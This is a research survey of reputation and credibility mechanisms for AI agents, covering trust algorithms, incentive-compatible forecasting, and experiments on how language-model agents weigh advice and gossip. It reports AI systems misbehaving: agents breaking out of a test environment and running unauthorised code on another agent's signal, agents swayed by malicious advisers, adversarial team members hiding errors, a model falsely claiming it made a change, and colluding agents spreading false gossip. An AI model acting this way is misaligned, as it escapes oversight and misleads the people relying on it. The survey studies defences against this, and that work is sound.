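In TRAVOS, each receiver forms its own view of A. EigenTrust, an algorithm that Sepandar Kamvar and two colleagues published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, instead calculates one score for each agent that applies across the whole network. Each agent divides one unit of trust among the others, in proportion to its good experiences with them. An agent's score is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the score of the agent that gave it.

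The definition is circular, but a computer can find the scores by starting with equal values and repeating the calculation until they settle. Suppose A splits its trust equally between C and D, C gives all its trust to A, and D splits its trust equally between A and C. The scores settle at 4/9 for A, 3/9 for C and 2/9 for D. A's score is the sum of C's full 3/9 and half of D's 2/9.

These scores rank agents but are not probabilities. They always add up to one, so A's score would fall if more agents joined, even if A stayed equally reliable. B therefore cannot compare 4/9 with its threshold of 0.8. EigenTrust also treats a good supplier as a good judge of other suppliers, whereas TRAVOS tests advice separately. A closed group could absorb trust by rating only its own members, so at every step the algorithm sends a fixed share of trust back to a few agents, which must be carefully chosen beforehand.

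### Cairn

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026, *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*) built Cairn, a public service where AI agents look up a data source, tool or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Each rating has a score from 0 to 1 and a weight, which is 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection alone. Raters can add a written reason and separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, speed and safety, and Cairn can rank tools within a subject by any one of these qualities.

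Cairn applies the beta rule with forgetting by the clock: old evidence loses half its weight every three days. It then pulls the result towards one half if there is little evidence. With n units of remaining evidence, confidence is c = n/(n + 3), and the published score is

c × (beta estimate) + (1 − c) × 0.5.

One worst-possible rating of a new tool gives a beta estimate of 1/3 and a confidence of 1/4, so the score drops only from 0.5 to 0.458. Ten perfect ratings on one day would instead raise it to 0.82. If nobody rates the tool for the next three days, its score falls to 0.72, and B would reject the tool because its threshold is 0.8. A receiver with a fixed threshold should therefore also check the confidence, which Cairn reports alongside the score.

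Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in a simulation where agents called on each other and then rated the results. They averaged 100 runs and pulled scores slightly more strongly towards one half than the live service does. For agents that were right only some of the time, the final scores differed from true accuracy by 0.017 on average.

How agents used the scores mattered as much as the formula. The test measured the detection of liars by F1, which combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that were correct, and equals 1 if both are perfect. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random, 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher scores, and 0.07 when they refused to deal with anyone below a fixed score and confidence. In the last case, agents stopped calling on those they suspected, so they gathered no new evidence against them, and the old evidence counted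 for less over time. B's own threshold has the same flaw, so B has good reason to keep checking a few claims from senders it no longer relies on.

Agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad were caught within the run in 95% of cases. Once caught, they lost most of their traffic, but then their bad ratings faded, other agents tried them again, and the cycle repeated. Agents that gave every peer a zero did almost no damage while they were a small minority, but as they approached half the population, nearly every honest agent ended up with a bad score. Cairn therefore still relies on the assumption that most raters are honest.

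The other tests used real data. Chard and colleagues took 894 recorded tasks and checked whether a search of the reviews would find the tool the agent had used. The tool was among the first five results 65% of the time. For tools with mostly bad reviews, the figure was 34%, compared with 72% for the rest, because complaints resemble a task description less closely than success stories do. An agent that searches by task is therefore less likely to find reviews of the tools it should avoid.

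They also had a language model rate three comments from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes (0.03) or the site's "karma" points (0.02). A second model re-rated 3,306 of the comments and mostly agreed with the first, with a correlation of 0.85. These results are good evidence that popularity and the ratings measure different things, but weaker evidence that the ratings measure reliability. Two models can share errors, and the low-rated comments were mostly lazy or self-promoting, not false.

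### Credibility scores inside a team of models

Agents that work on one answer together pose a different problem, because only the team's answer gets a verdict. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a starting score of, say, 0.5. After every question, a judge model grades the team's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The update is

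new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × grade),

where η sets the size of the step. With η at 0.5, an agent that contributed 40% of a fully correct answer would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and for a completely wrong answer it would fall to 0.4. A coordinator model sees the scores when it combines the agents' next answers. An agent whose correct answer the team ignored has a contribution near zero, so it gets almost no credit for having been right.

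The main experiment teamed two faithful agents with three that were instructed to introduce subtle errors. All five ran on small models (Llama 3.2, Mistral or Qwen2.5). A coordinator that saw the scores did between 7 percentage points worse and 51 points better than one that did not, with both extremes on open-ended research questions. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the gains were between 6 and 20 points. In another test, on MMLU mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five agents were adversaries, while simpler methods never passed 24%.

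Majority voting still beat the credibility scores on GSM8K, even when three of the five agents were adversaries. But this was a mild test, because the adversaries sometimes switched to the correct answer during discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that they did this either to hide or because a faithful agent had persuaded them.

The scores also depend on the judge's accuracy. When a small Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 54%. On a set of programming tasks that GPT-4o mini judged poorly, the scored team solved 12% to 16% of the problems, compared with 32% for a single agent before any discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge good enough to run the system might do better by answering the questions itself.

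### What a sender that wants influence will report

A credibility record gives a sender influence over B's decisions, so the sender may choose its reports to improve its record. This is a problem even if the sender, unlike one paid for being believed, has no stake in whether B believes any particular claim.

Under the beta rule, the best strategy is to make many easy claims and stay silent on hard ones. The labels do not matter, so A has no reason to choose them carefully. A method that discards unusual opinions encourages advisers to repeat what they expect the others to say. In a scored team, an agent does best by contributing heavily to questions the team will probably get right. Ebrahimi and colleagues hide the contribution figures from the agents to discourage this.

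In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) study several senders that each state a probability for the same event. B gives each sender a weight and bases its own prediction on the weighted reports. When the outcome is known, B multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss, where the loss measures how far the report was from the outcome. A *selfish expert* is a sender that picks its report to maximise its own expected weight.

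If the loss is the absolute error (the distance between the report and the outcome), this rule rewards senders for overstating their certainty, as absolute error also does when B grades single claims. A sender that believes an event has a probability of 0.6 expects a loss of 0.48 if it reports 0.6, but only 0.40 if it reports 1.

This can destroy the information B wants. In an example by Roughgarden and Schrijvers, one sender believes 0.49 and another believes 1. Their average belief is about 0.75, which clearly favours the event, but the first sender reports 0, so B sees two opposed predictions. The concern is also practical, because the election site FiveThirtyEight publicly rated polling firms and at the time measured their performance mainly by absolute error.

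Roughgarden and Schrijvers measure the damage by B's *regret*, which is B's total loss minus that of the best single sender, chosen with hindsight. A method has *no regret* if the average regret per event shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows. They prove that if B's own loss is the absolute error, no natural method of this kind can have no regret with selfish senders. Their best method that keeps senders honest and chooses between outcomes at random can lose up to 2.62 times as much as the best sender in the long run. If the senders are honest anyway, a method can bring this ratio down to 1.

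Squared error, as in the Brier score, removes the temptation, and the standard updating method works without any other change.

#### The trouble with shares

That solution assumes that a sender cares about its absolute weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that influence is relative, because doubling every sender's weight would leave their influence unchanged. A sender wants a larger share of the total weight, which B calculates by *normalising* the weights, dividing each one by their sum. This brings the temptation back even under squared error.

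Suppose ten senders start with equal weights and η is 0.5. Nine report that an event is impossible, while the tenth, A, believes it has a probability of 0.5. The nine each lose half their weight if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A good score raises A's share of the total weight more when the others do badly, so A gains by overstating the event's probability. A does best by reporting about 0.62 instead of its true belief of 0.5, which raises its expected share slightly, from 12.57% to 12.66%.

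### The Weighted-Score Update

Freeman and colleagues fix this by treating each share as a sum of money that its owner bets. A sender with share w and loss ℓ receives a payout of

w(1 − ℓ + L),

where L is the average loss of all the senders, weighted by their shares. Senders that beat the average make a profit and the others pay for it, so the total stays at 1 and B never has to normalise.

Betting everything each time would be too harsh, because a sender that did badly while the others did well could lose nearly all its influence and need a long time to recover. Each sender therefore bets only a fraction η of its share, at most half, and keeps the rest:

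new weight = ηw(1 − ℓ + L) + (1 − η)w = w(1 − η(ℓ − L)).

Suppose two senders each have a weight of 0.5 under the Weighted-Score Update, and η is 0.5. The first gives a claim a probability of 0.9, the second gives it 0.1, and the claim turns out to be false. Their squared losses are 0.81 and 0.01, which each differ from the average of 0.41 by 0.40. The first sender's new weight is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.4, and the second's is 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.6.

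To see why honesty pays, separate A's own loss from the average, which includes it. If A has weight w and loss ℓ, its new weight is

w(1 − η(1 − w)ℓ + η × (the other senders' weighted losses)).

A cannot affect the last term. The middle term falls linearly as A's loss rises, so A maximises its expected weight by minimising its expected loss. Under squared error, it does this by reporting what it believes. The normalised weights above were not linear in A's loss, because that loss also appeared in the denominator.

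#### How well B does

With K senders and T claims, Freeman and colleagues prove that B's total regret is at most 2√(T ln K) if B sets η to √(ln K / T). For ten senders and 1,000 claims, this bound is about 96, or 0.096 per claim. That is loose, since a sender that answers 0.5 to everything loses only 0.25 per claim. For 100,000 claims, the bound falls below 0.01 per claim. The bound is also relative to the best sender, so B will still do badly if all ten are poor.

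They tested the update on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight competition, using the few hundred people each season who had predicted all 267 games. The update performed almost identically to the standard method, whose normalised weights reward dishonesty. Hedge, another established method, did better than both but does not guarantee honesty either. Every method received the same forecasts, so the test compared their accuracy but could not show whether forecasters would have lied under the other two methods.

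#### When B hears only one sender

The guarantee requires B to see every sender's report on every claim. If each report costs money, B may consult only one sender at a time. In Freeman and colleagues' adaptation of the update, B chooses a sender at random according to the weights, with a small extra chance for every sender. To make up for the reports it does not see, B divides the chosen sender's loss by the probability of choosing that sender. The regret of this version grows in proportion to T^(2/3) instead of the square root of T. Ignoring constants, the regret over a million claims is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

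In April 2024, Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta proved in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* that this version cannot do better in the worst case, whatever settings B chooses. They left open whether a different honest method could. A month later, Zimmert and Marinov showed in *Incentive-compatible Bandits* that a very small change is enough: reducing each observed loss slightly, and by more for senders that B rarely consults. Each new weight still depends linearly on the loss, so senders still do best by reporting honestly. The regret now grows with the square root of T, up to a logarithmic factor, which shows that the higher regret in this setting came from the earlier method and not from requiring honesty.

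#### Senders that look further ahead

The Weighted-Score Update also assumes that A cares only about its weight after the current claim. A real supplier of information would also care about its later weight, which depends on a product of many updates. The current report changes the averages in all of them, so a far-sighted sender can sometimes gain by misreporting. The gain was negligible in the examples that Freeman and colleagues found. They proposed a different method that keeps far-sighted senders honest. Its regret seemed to shrink in tests, but they could not prove that it always would.

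Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, gave the first method with both properties. It replaces weights with a lottery over the whole history:

1. For each past claim, B picks one sender at random.
2. B gives that sender a penalty point with a probability of 1/2 plus a quarter of its loss on that claim.
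3. B relies on the sender with the fewest points, using a small random number to break ties.
4. Before the next claim, B discards all the points and draws them again.

A's chance of a point from any claim increases linearly with its loss on that claim. A false report can only raise that chance, and it doesn't affect the points from other claims. A therefore does best by reporting honestly, whether it wants B to choose it tomorrow or in a year.

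With N senders, the regret is on the order of √(TN) times a logarithm of T, while the Weighted-Score Update's bound grows with N only as √(ln N). Going from 10 senders to 100 multiplies the new bound by about 3.2 but the Weighted-Score Update's by only about 1.4. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that any exactly truthful method must have this stronger dependence on N when senders are far-sighted, but they have no proof.

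Their result also assumes that each sender treats outcomes and its rivals' reports as independent across claims. This assumption is reasonable for claims about unrelated suppliers but fails for daily claims about one warehouse, where Tuesday's stock depends heavily on Monday's.

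## How language-model agents treat sources with a track record

The formulas above assume that ordinary software calculates A's credibility. B's developers could instead put A's past claims into the prompt and let B's language model decide how much to believe the next one. This works only if the model judges the record correctly and uses it when deciding.

### Judging peers by their past answers

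*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how models treat peers with a track record, using exam questions and programming problems. A model saw how several other agents, its peers, had answered five earlier questions, then saw their answers to a new question and had to give its own. The earlier answers were not marked right or wrong, so the model had to grade them itself. In one example, four peers gave four different dates for the first day of spring in the United States, and a model that knows the date can tell which peer was right.

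Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, rewarding correct final answers. The simplest version had two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. When the models could read the peers' reasoning on the new question, they solved 84% to 87% of mathematics and programming problems, compared with 38% to 65% for models trained to work alone.

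To test whether the history contributed to this, Zhou and colleagues reversed the peers' roles on the final question only, so that the peer with the perfect history gave a wrong answer and the peer with the terrible history gave the correct one. A model that relied on the history should have followed the wrong peer and done much worse, but scores changed by only −5 to +3 points. The models had hardly used the history and were picking whichever argument looked better. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 49% when both peers gave wrong answers, which shows that the models still relied heavily on their peers.

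#### Splitting the judgement from the answer

Epistemic Context Learning divides the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes an assessment of each peer, so a persuasive new argument cannot influence the assessment. In the second, it sees that assessment, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history.

During training, the model must end the first stage by naming the most reliable peer, and it receives a reward of 1 if the name is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second stage rewards a correct final answer. Zhou and colleagues also tried adding the naming reward for a model that saw everything at once. With only the peers' answers visible, Qwen's accuracy on programming problems fell from 75.7% to 55.4%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from clues in the current round. With two stages and the peers' reasoning visible,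 Qwen solved every test problem in both subjects, compared with 86.5% for ordinary one-stage training.

A harder test gave eight models four peers, one always right and three always wrong. Zhou and colleagues trained the two smallest models and only prompted the other six to work in two stages. The table shows results for five of the models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, when they saw the peers' answers but not their reasoning.

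| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | Peers assessed from history first | Same, with peers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B (trained) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 3-8B (trained) | 71.1% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

The large drops in the last column show that the models now relied on the history, and that this reliance hurts them when a good source goes wrong. Gemini 3 Flash gained 13 points from knowing whom to trust, but with the peers flipped it did 19 points worse than it would have alone. When it wrote a free-form assessment instead of naming one peer, its score fell from 96.7% to 46.7%. GPT-5-mini lost much less, probably because it kept checking the answers itself, but it also gained less from the history.

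Zhou and colleagues tried to limit the damage by also giving the second stage the model's own independent answer. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, with every peer wrong, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 35% to 55%, still below the 72.5% it reached when it saw the wrong answers without any history.

Without special training, the three larger models in the table named the reliable peer at least 93% of the time on MMLU-Pro and at least 85% of the time on GPQA. The two small models did so 40% to 53% of the time on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. A model that cannot answer the old questions has trouble grading other agents' answers to them. B has an advantage because it learns from deliveries whether A was right and can record the result beside each old claim.

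The benefits were smaller when the peers were four ordinary models of very different strength. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse with the history than without it (85.6% against 87.8%), perhaps because the strongest peer came from its own model family and its answers added little new information. The test sets had only 90 and 40 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

B also has to detect smaller differences in reliability than the one between a perfect peer and a hopeless one. A sender that is right 75% of the time has a 24% chance of getting five claims in a row right, so no model could reliably distinguish it from a better sender using only five past answers.

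### Following a malicious adviser

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack an outside company, but it ran unauthorised code after another agent wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, cite this incident as the reason for testing how easily advice sways agents that can do a task well on their own.

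The experiment used 24 tasks of three kinds. An agent had to find a safe download among websites that included real malware, choose the best of four online listings while avoiding a real scam, or pick the one code change out of four that safely repaired a security flaw. An adviser running on GPT-5 knew the correct choice and sent a sentence or two of advice at every step. The honest version of the adviser argued for the correct choice, and the malicious version argued against it or for a bad one. The agent knew only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

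The six agents were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. On average, they solved 71% of the tasks without advice, 91% with honest advice and 31% with malicious advice. In the shopping task, they chose the best listing 22% of the time when given malicious advice, about as often as they would have by picking at random.

Skill at a task did not predict resistance to bad advice. When given bad advice, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero on the website task but only from 70% to 60% on the code task.

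Robinson and colleagues then asked each agent to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and +0.54 for honest advice. The agents could therefore often recognise bad advice when asked to evaluate it, but without being asked, they either did not evaluate it or did not act on their evaluation. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust and suggest that training models to please users may have caused it. Their experiment is better evidence of naive trust than of this cause, which they did not test.

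#### The vigilance harness

Their remedy is a *vigilance harness*, a program around the model that keeps its own running estimate of the adviser. It sends the model three separate queries, so that the adviser's arguments reach only one of them:

1. One query reads the advice and extracts the action it recommends.
2. Another rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice. Call this rating v.
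3. A third chooses the model's own preferred action, also without seeing the advice.

The program then updates λ, its estimate of how useful the adviser is, which starts at 0.5. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of such advice from a well-meaning adviser and (1 − v)/2 as the likelihood from a malicious one. Bayes' rule gives a revised estimate λ′, and the program moves part of the way towards it:

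new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (λ′ − λ).

Suppose the model rates the first suggestion −0.6. The likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.8, so λ′ is 0.2 and λ drops to 0.41. A suggestion rated +0.8 would instead raise λ to 0.66.

If the adviser and the model prefer different actions, the program compares λ with τ, the model's usual success rate on the task, and follows the one with the higher value. With τ at 0.71, it would still reject the suggestion rated +0.8. A second suggestion with the same rating would raise λ to 0.77, and the program would then follow the adviser.

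Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a warning in the prompt that the advice might be helpful or manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if the agent believed the advice was correct.

| Protection | Tasks solved with honest advice | Tasks solved with malicious advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 31% |
| Warning in the prompt | 76% | 49% |
| Vigilance harness | 74% | 67% |

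Under malicious advice, the harness helped twice as much as the warning, and it reduced performance by about the same amount under honest advice. On the code task, the warning helped by less than one point and the harness by 22. However, agents with the harness did about as well as agents with no adviser, whether the advice was honest or malicious, so much of the protection seems to come from ignoring advice. The harness also used more tokens than the warning, and it needs a reasonable value of τ. With τ set to 0.2, it followed the advice almost every time, and the agents solved only 1% of the tasks under malicious advice.

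The harness has no data on how the advice turned out. It estimates the adviser's reliability entirely from the model's ratings, so errors in rating actions also distort that estimate. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the simple warning protected them better than the harness did. B could reduce this weakness by updating λ from deliveries when they arrive and using the model's ratings only until then.

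### Accepting corrections and resisting false ones

Robinson and colleagues' two columns matter equally, because an agent that ignores all advice will resist every malicious adviser. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) measured the same trade-off in seven models when a user disagreed with them.

The researchers first collected questions that each model answered consistently and sorted them by whether its answer was right. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer where the model was right, and for the correct answer where it was wrong. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook, but never gave an argument. The table shows how often four of the models gave in when the user claimed expertise. Two rows show the results when the models were also told to change an answer only if a new check or a specific argument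 supported the change.

| Model | Gave in when the user was wrong | Gave in when the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 7% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna, with evidence instruction | 1% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 92% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 75% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with evidence instruction | 11% | 38% |

The instruction nearly eliminated Llama's problem in the middle column, but the last column shows that Llama also began to reject most valid corrections. The original Llama did best of all the models in the last column, although it gave in to almost everyone, so neither column is enough to judge a model by itself.

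Basta and colleagues separate the two effects with signal detection theory, a method for studying yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. If H is the rate of giving in to a user who is right and F the rate for a user who is wrong, the model's discrimination is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A model that gives in equally often in both cases scores zero. A second measure, the bias, describes how readily it gives in overall. Under claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna scored 1.75 for discrimination and DeepSeek 0.48. The evidence instruction made GPT-6 Luna more stubborn but did not reliably improve its discrimination under any kind of pressure. Llama's discrimination did improve, though part of that gain may come from the difficulty of measuring a model that originally gave in nearly every time.

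Whether a receiver should resist correction depends on how often the source correcting it is right. Suppose users claiming expertise challenge 100 of Llama's answers and are right half the time. At the rates in the table, Llama would end with about 51 correct answers without the instruction and 64 with it. If the users were right 90% of the time, it would end with about 89 correct answers without the instruction and 43 with it. The simulated users had no track record, so the models could not adjust for the users' accuracy, which a credibility record would provide.

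Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give in to the user, even though none of them could look the book up. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. DeepSeek gave in 97% of the time when the textbook was invented and 93% of the time when it was real. More forceful wording generally had little effect, though the two GPT-6 models gave in less often when the user made a stronger claim. The citation result matters for B because merely naming a source can make a model more likely to give in.

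The models did much better when they had a definite check. In a second experiment, they acted as customer-support agents who were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message reported that the user had passed verification. Five of the seven never made an unauthorised change in 960 conversations each. One of them was Llama, which had earlier abandoned nearly every correct answer. The exceptions were two small models. Ministral 3B made the change in 36% of the unverified conversations in which the user claimed authority, and Ministral 8B sometimes told users that it had made a change when it had not.

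### Spreading reputation by talk

So far, each model has judged its sources alone. B could also hear about A from other agents. Two groups of researchers have tested whether this kind of talk keeps language-model agents cooperative. Their agents choose whether to help or exploit each other, so the results are more about how agents behave than whether their claims are accurate.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepuNet, a system in which 20 GPT-4o mini agents assess each other. After an encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner with a score from −1 to 1, assesses its own standing, and decides whether to stay in contact. If it judged the encounter good or bad, it can tell another agent, which then revises its assessment of the partner.

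The agents faced the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by exploiting the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. They also faced a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game in which one agent could break a promise to share the returns. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
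|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Stored assessments, no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, no stored assessments | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperation depended almost entirely on the stored assessments. Agents in the bottom row still had a general memory of what had happened to them, but cooperation collapsed without a step that turned those memories into an opinion of each partner. The designers also prompted agents to reconsider each relationship after an encounter, and gave some agents a preference for the common good from the start. RepuNet therefore shows that a reputation system can sustain cooperation in a mixed group, but not that purely selfish agents would build one.

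#### Gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, removed the built-in altruism by instructing every agent to maximise its own long-term payoff in a donation game. A donor can give up c of its own payoff to give a recipient a larger benefit b. The two never meet again, so the recipient cannot return the favour, but it can send a public message about what the donor did.

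In the next round, the donor becomes a recipient and depends on another agent's generosity. If others refuse to help anyone with a bad reputation, an agent that keeps c now loses b one round later. If one unit of payoff next round is worth γ today, giving is worthwhile when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can be stable under this condition if the game has no fixed end. Universal refusal is also stable, so the theory does not predict which outcome language models will reach.

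Eight models played the game with γ at 0.99. Without gossip, six never gave anything, while GPT-4o mini gave 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, the rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode, which had given nothing without it. When the game had a known last round, which makes giving irrational throughout, the reasoning models mostly refused to give despite the gossip, while some chat models kept giving. The reasoning models seem to have cooperated because it was in their interest.

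Gossip added only a few points in RepuNet but accounted for most of the difference in the donation game. RepuNet's agents could meet the same partners repeatedly and learn from experience, whereas agents in the donation game could learn about a stranger only through gossip.

The agents were not preset to be honest or kind, but they did not invent the reputation system either. Zhu and colleagues gave them a free public channel, a complete log of past messages, five graded tones for praise and criticism, and a prompt to reflect on their strategy. Replacing the messages with a 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents shared a convention about what the numbers meant, and several models did worse even with the convention.

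The system also coped with some bad actors. Agents gave less and less to a newcomer that never gave. In another test, two colluding agents refused to give, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. Most models still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted reports that did not match it.

#### Reporting bad conduct

About 90% of the gossip in RepuNet's energy-saving scenario was positive, according to an automatic sentiment classifier. Ren and colleagues conclude that language-model agents prefer to share good news. But most agents in that scenario behaved well, so there was little bad conduct to report, and the figure alone cannot show that agents withheld bad news.

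Zhu and colleagues' results are more informative because they separate the messages by whether the donor gave. Most models praised donors that gave. When a donor refused, the reasoning models mostly criticised it, while the chat models mostly made neutral comments. Some agents also praised donors that had refused, or criticised donors that had given. A shared record that relies on free-form comments could therefore miss much of the bad conduct that chat models observe. Asking contributors for an explicit verdict alongside the comment would make such omissions easier to spot.

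### What B should leave to its model

B's model can judge old claims in a field it knows well and pick out a clearly better source if it is asked to do so before it reads the new message. It can also give a useful rating of a proposed action when it cannot see the adviser's arguments. The same kind of model may ignore the history or follow a persuasive but unfamiliar source when it has to decide everything in one conversation.

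Software should therefore store the verdicts and calculate p. None of these experiments tested whether a model could turn a mixed record, such as 57 true claims out of 60, into a probability, or learn that one sender's stated 0.9 should be treated as 0.7. The update rules in the previous section do both with little computation, and a sender cannot change their results through persuasion.

B's software can then show p to the model in a system message, much as the support agents saw the result of a verification check. Most models in that experiment followed the check's result under pressure, but Ministral 3B's failures are a reason for the ordering software to enforce the 0.8 threshold itself.

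## When a good record fails to keep a sender honest

B's software can use A's past claims to estimate the probability that the next one is true, but the estimate is useful only if A keeps behaving as it has. Having a good record can give A a reason to lie, because B acts on a trusted sender's false claims as readily as on its true ones.

### What a free message can convey

Suppose first that A and B deal only once, so A has no record to protect. Its message is then *cheap talk*, meaning that sending it doesn't in itself affect A's payoff or commit A to anything. If A earns a commission on every order, it will write "400 units, 0.9" whether or not the units exist. B can work this out, so the message should not change B's estimate.

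When the conflict of interest is milder, the sender can still convey some information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender that knows a number and a receiver that must act on it. For example, A might know how many units B should order, with every number from 0 to 1,000 equally likely. A earns a commission, so it wants B to order 120 units more than is best for B. B cannot trust an exact figure, because A would add 120 to it, and if B subtracted 120 to compensate, A would add 240.

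However, A can credibly say whether the right number is above or below 260. B then orders the middle of the range A reports, which is 130 units if A says "below" and 630 if A says "above". If the right number is exactly 260, A wants an order of 380, which is 250 away from both, so it does not care which message it sends. If the right number is lower, A prefers the order of 130, and if it is higher, A prefers 630, so A has no reason to lie.

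Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the general formula for losses that grow with the square of the distance from each side's ideal. If b is the sender's bias as a share of the whole range, each interval is longer than the one before by 4b, and the largest possible number of intervals is

−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up.

A bias of 10 units in 1,000 allows seven intervals, a bias of 40 allows four, a bias of 80 allows three, and a bias of 120 allows two. With a bias of 250 or more, there is only one interval, so A's message conveys nothing.

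"At least 260" is vague but true. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) shows that every equilibrium of this game has a version in which the sender makes only true statements, although the sender cannot always tell the whole truth. A rule that punished only false statements would therefore not give B the missing detail.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the sender's position and collected 39,569 messages. Without hints about the theory, the models stated the true number plus their own bias rather than being vague, so B could recover the true number by subtracting a constant. At a bias of 0.12, the messages carried 82% of the available information, compared with 18% in the theory's most informative equilibrium.

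This is weak evidence that the models prefer honesty. The receiver was a statistical program that had learned to correct each sender's exaggeration, and a sender would have earned less by being vague than by disclosing everything. Some models could also be vague. When the prompt gave the right number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages.

Senders that learn from rewards can learn to give advice that serves only themselves. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), the sender was rewarded for diamonds and the receiver for apples, and both learned by trial and error. When the receiver could see little of its surroundings, the sender typically learned to do this. Receivers that could see more got better advice, unless the two sides' interests were very far apart.

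Lying can also have direct consequences for the sender, such as a penalty after a random check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) finds that senders still exaggerate, though less as the consequences become more severe. Receivers expect the exaggeration and discount it, so they would infer a smaller number from a truthful report of 400. Even a sender that is reluctant to lie therefore inflates its figures. On a scale with a maximum, such as a probability, the senders with the strongest cases all report values at the top, where B cannot tell them apart.

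### Building credibility and spending it

Repeated dealings give a sender credibility to lose. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver that is unsure of the sender's motives. The sender becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. A sender whose interests oppose the receiver's can therefore provide such information until a lie is worth more to it than the credibility the lie would destroy.

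Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be a friend, which always tells the truth, or an opportunist, which tells the truth on 60% of small claims. One true claim raises the probability that A is a friend from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 0.63. Five true claims raise it to 0.93.

But an opportunist waiting for a large order has little reason to lie about small ones. If it always tells the truth about them, even 500 true claims leave the probability at 0.5. By then, the beta rule would give A an estimate of 501/502. B can use that estimate to predict the next small claim but can learn almost nothing from it about a large one. B can keep a separate record for large orders, but it will be short.

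Who sets the stakes also matters. Atakan et al. (2020) consider an investor who chooses how much to save before taking advice, and an adviser who controls which investments the client hears about. If A decides which suppliers to mention, it can hold back the largest deal until it is ready to lie.

### A reputation for keeping promises

Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) report a more encouraging result about promises in *A reputation for honesty*. They study a seller that sells once to each of a long series of buyers. Before each sale, the seller learns its costs and gets a good idea of what it can deliver, then announces what it intends to do. The buyer sees this announcement and whether the seller kept its word in each earlier sale. An honest seller keeps every promise it can, while an opportunistic one may break any promise.

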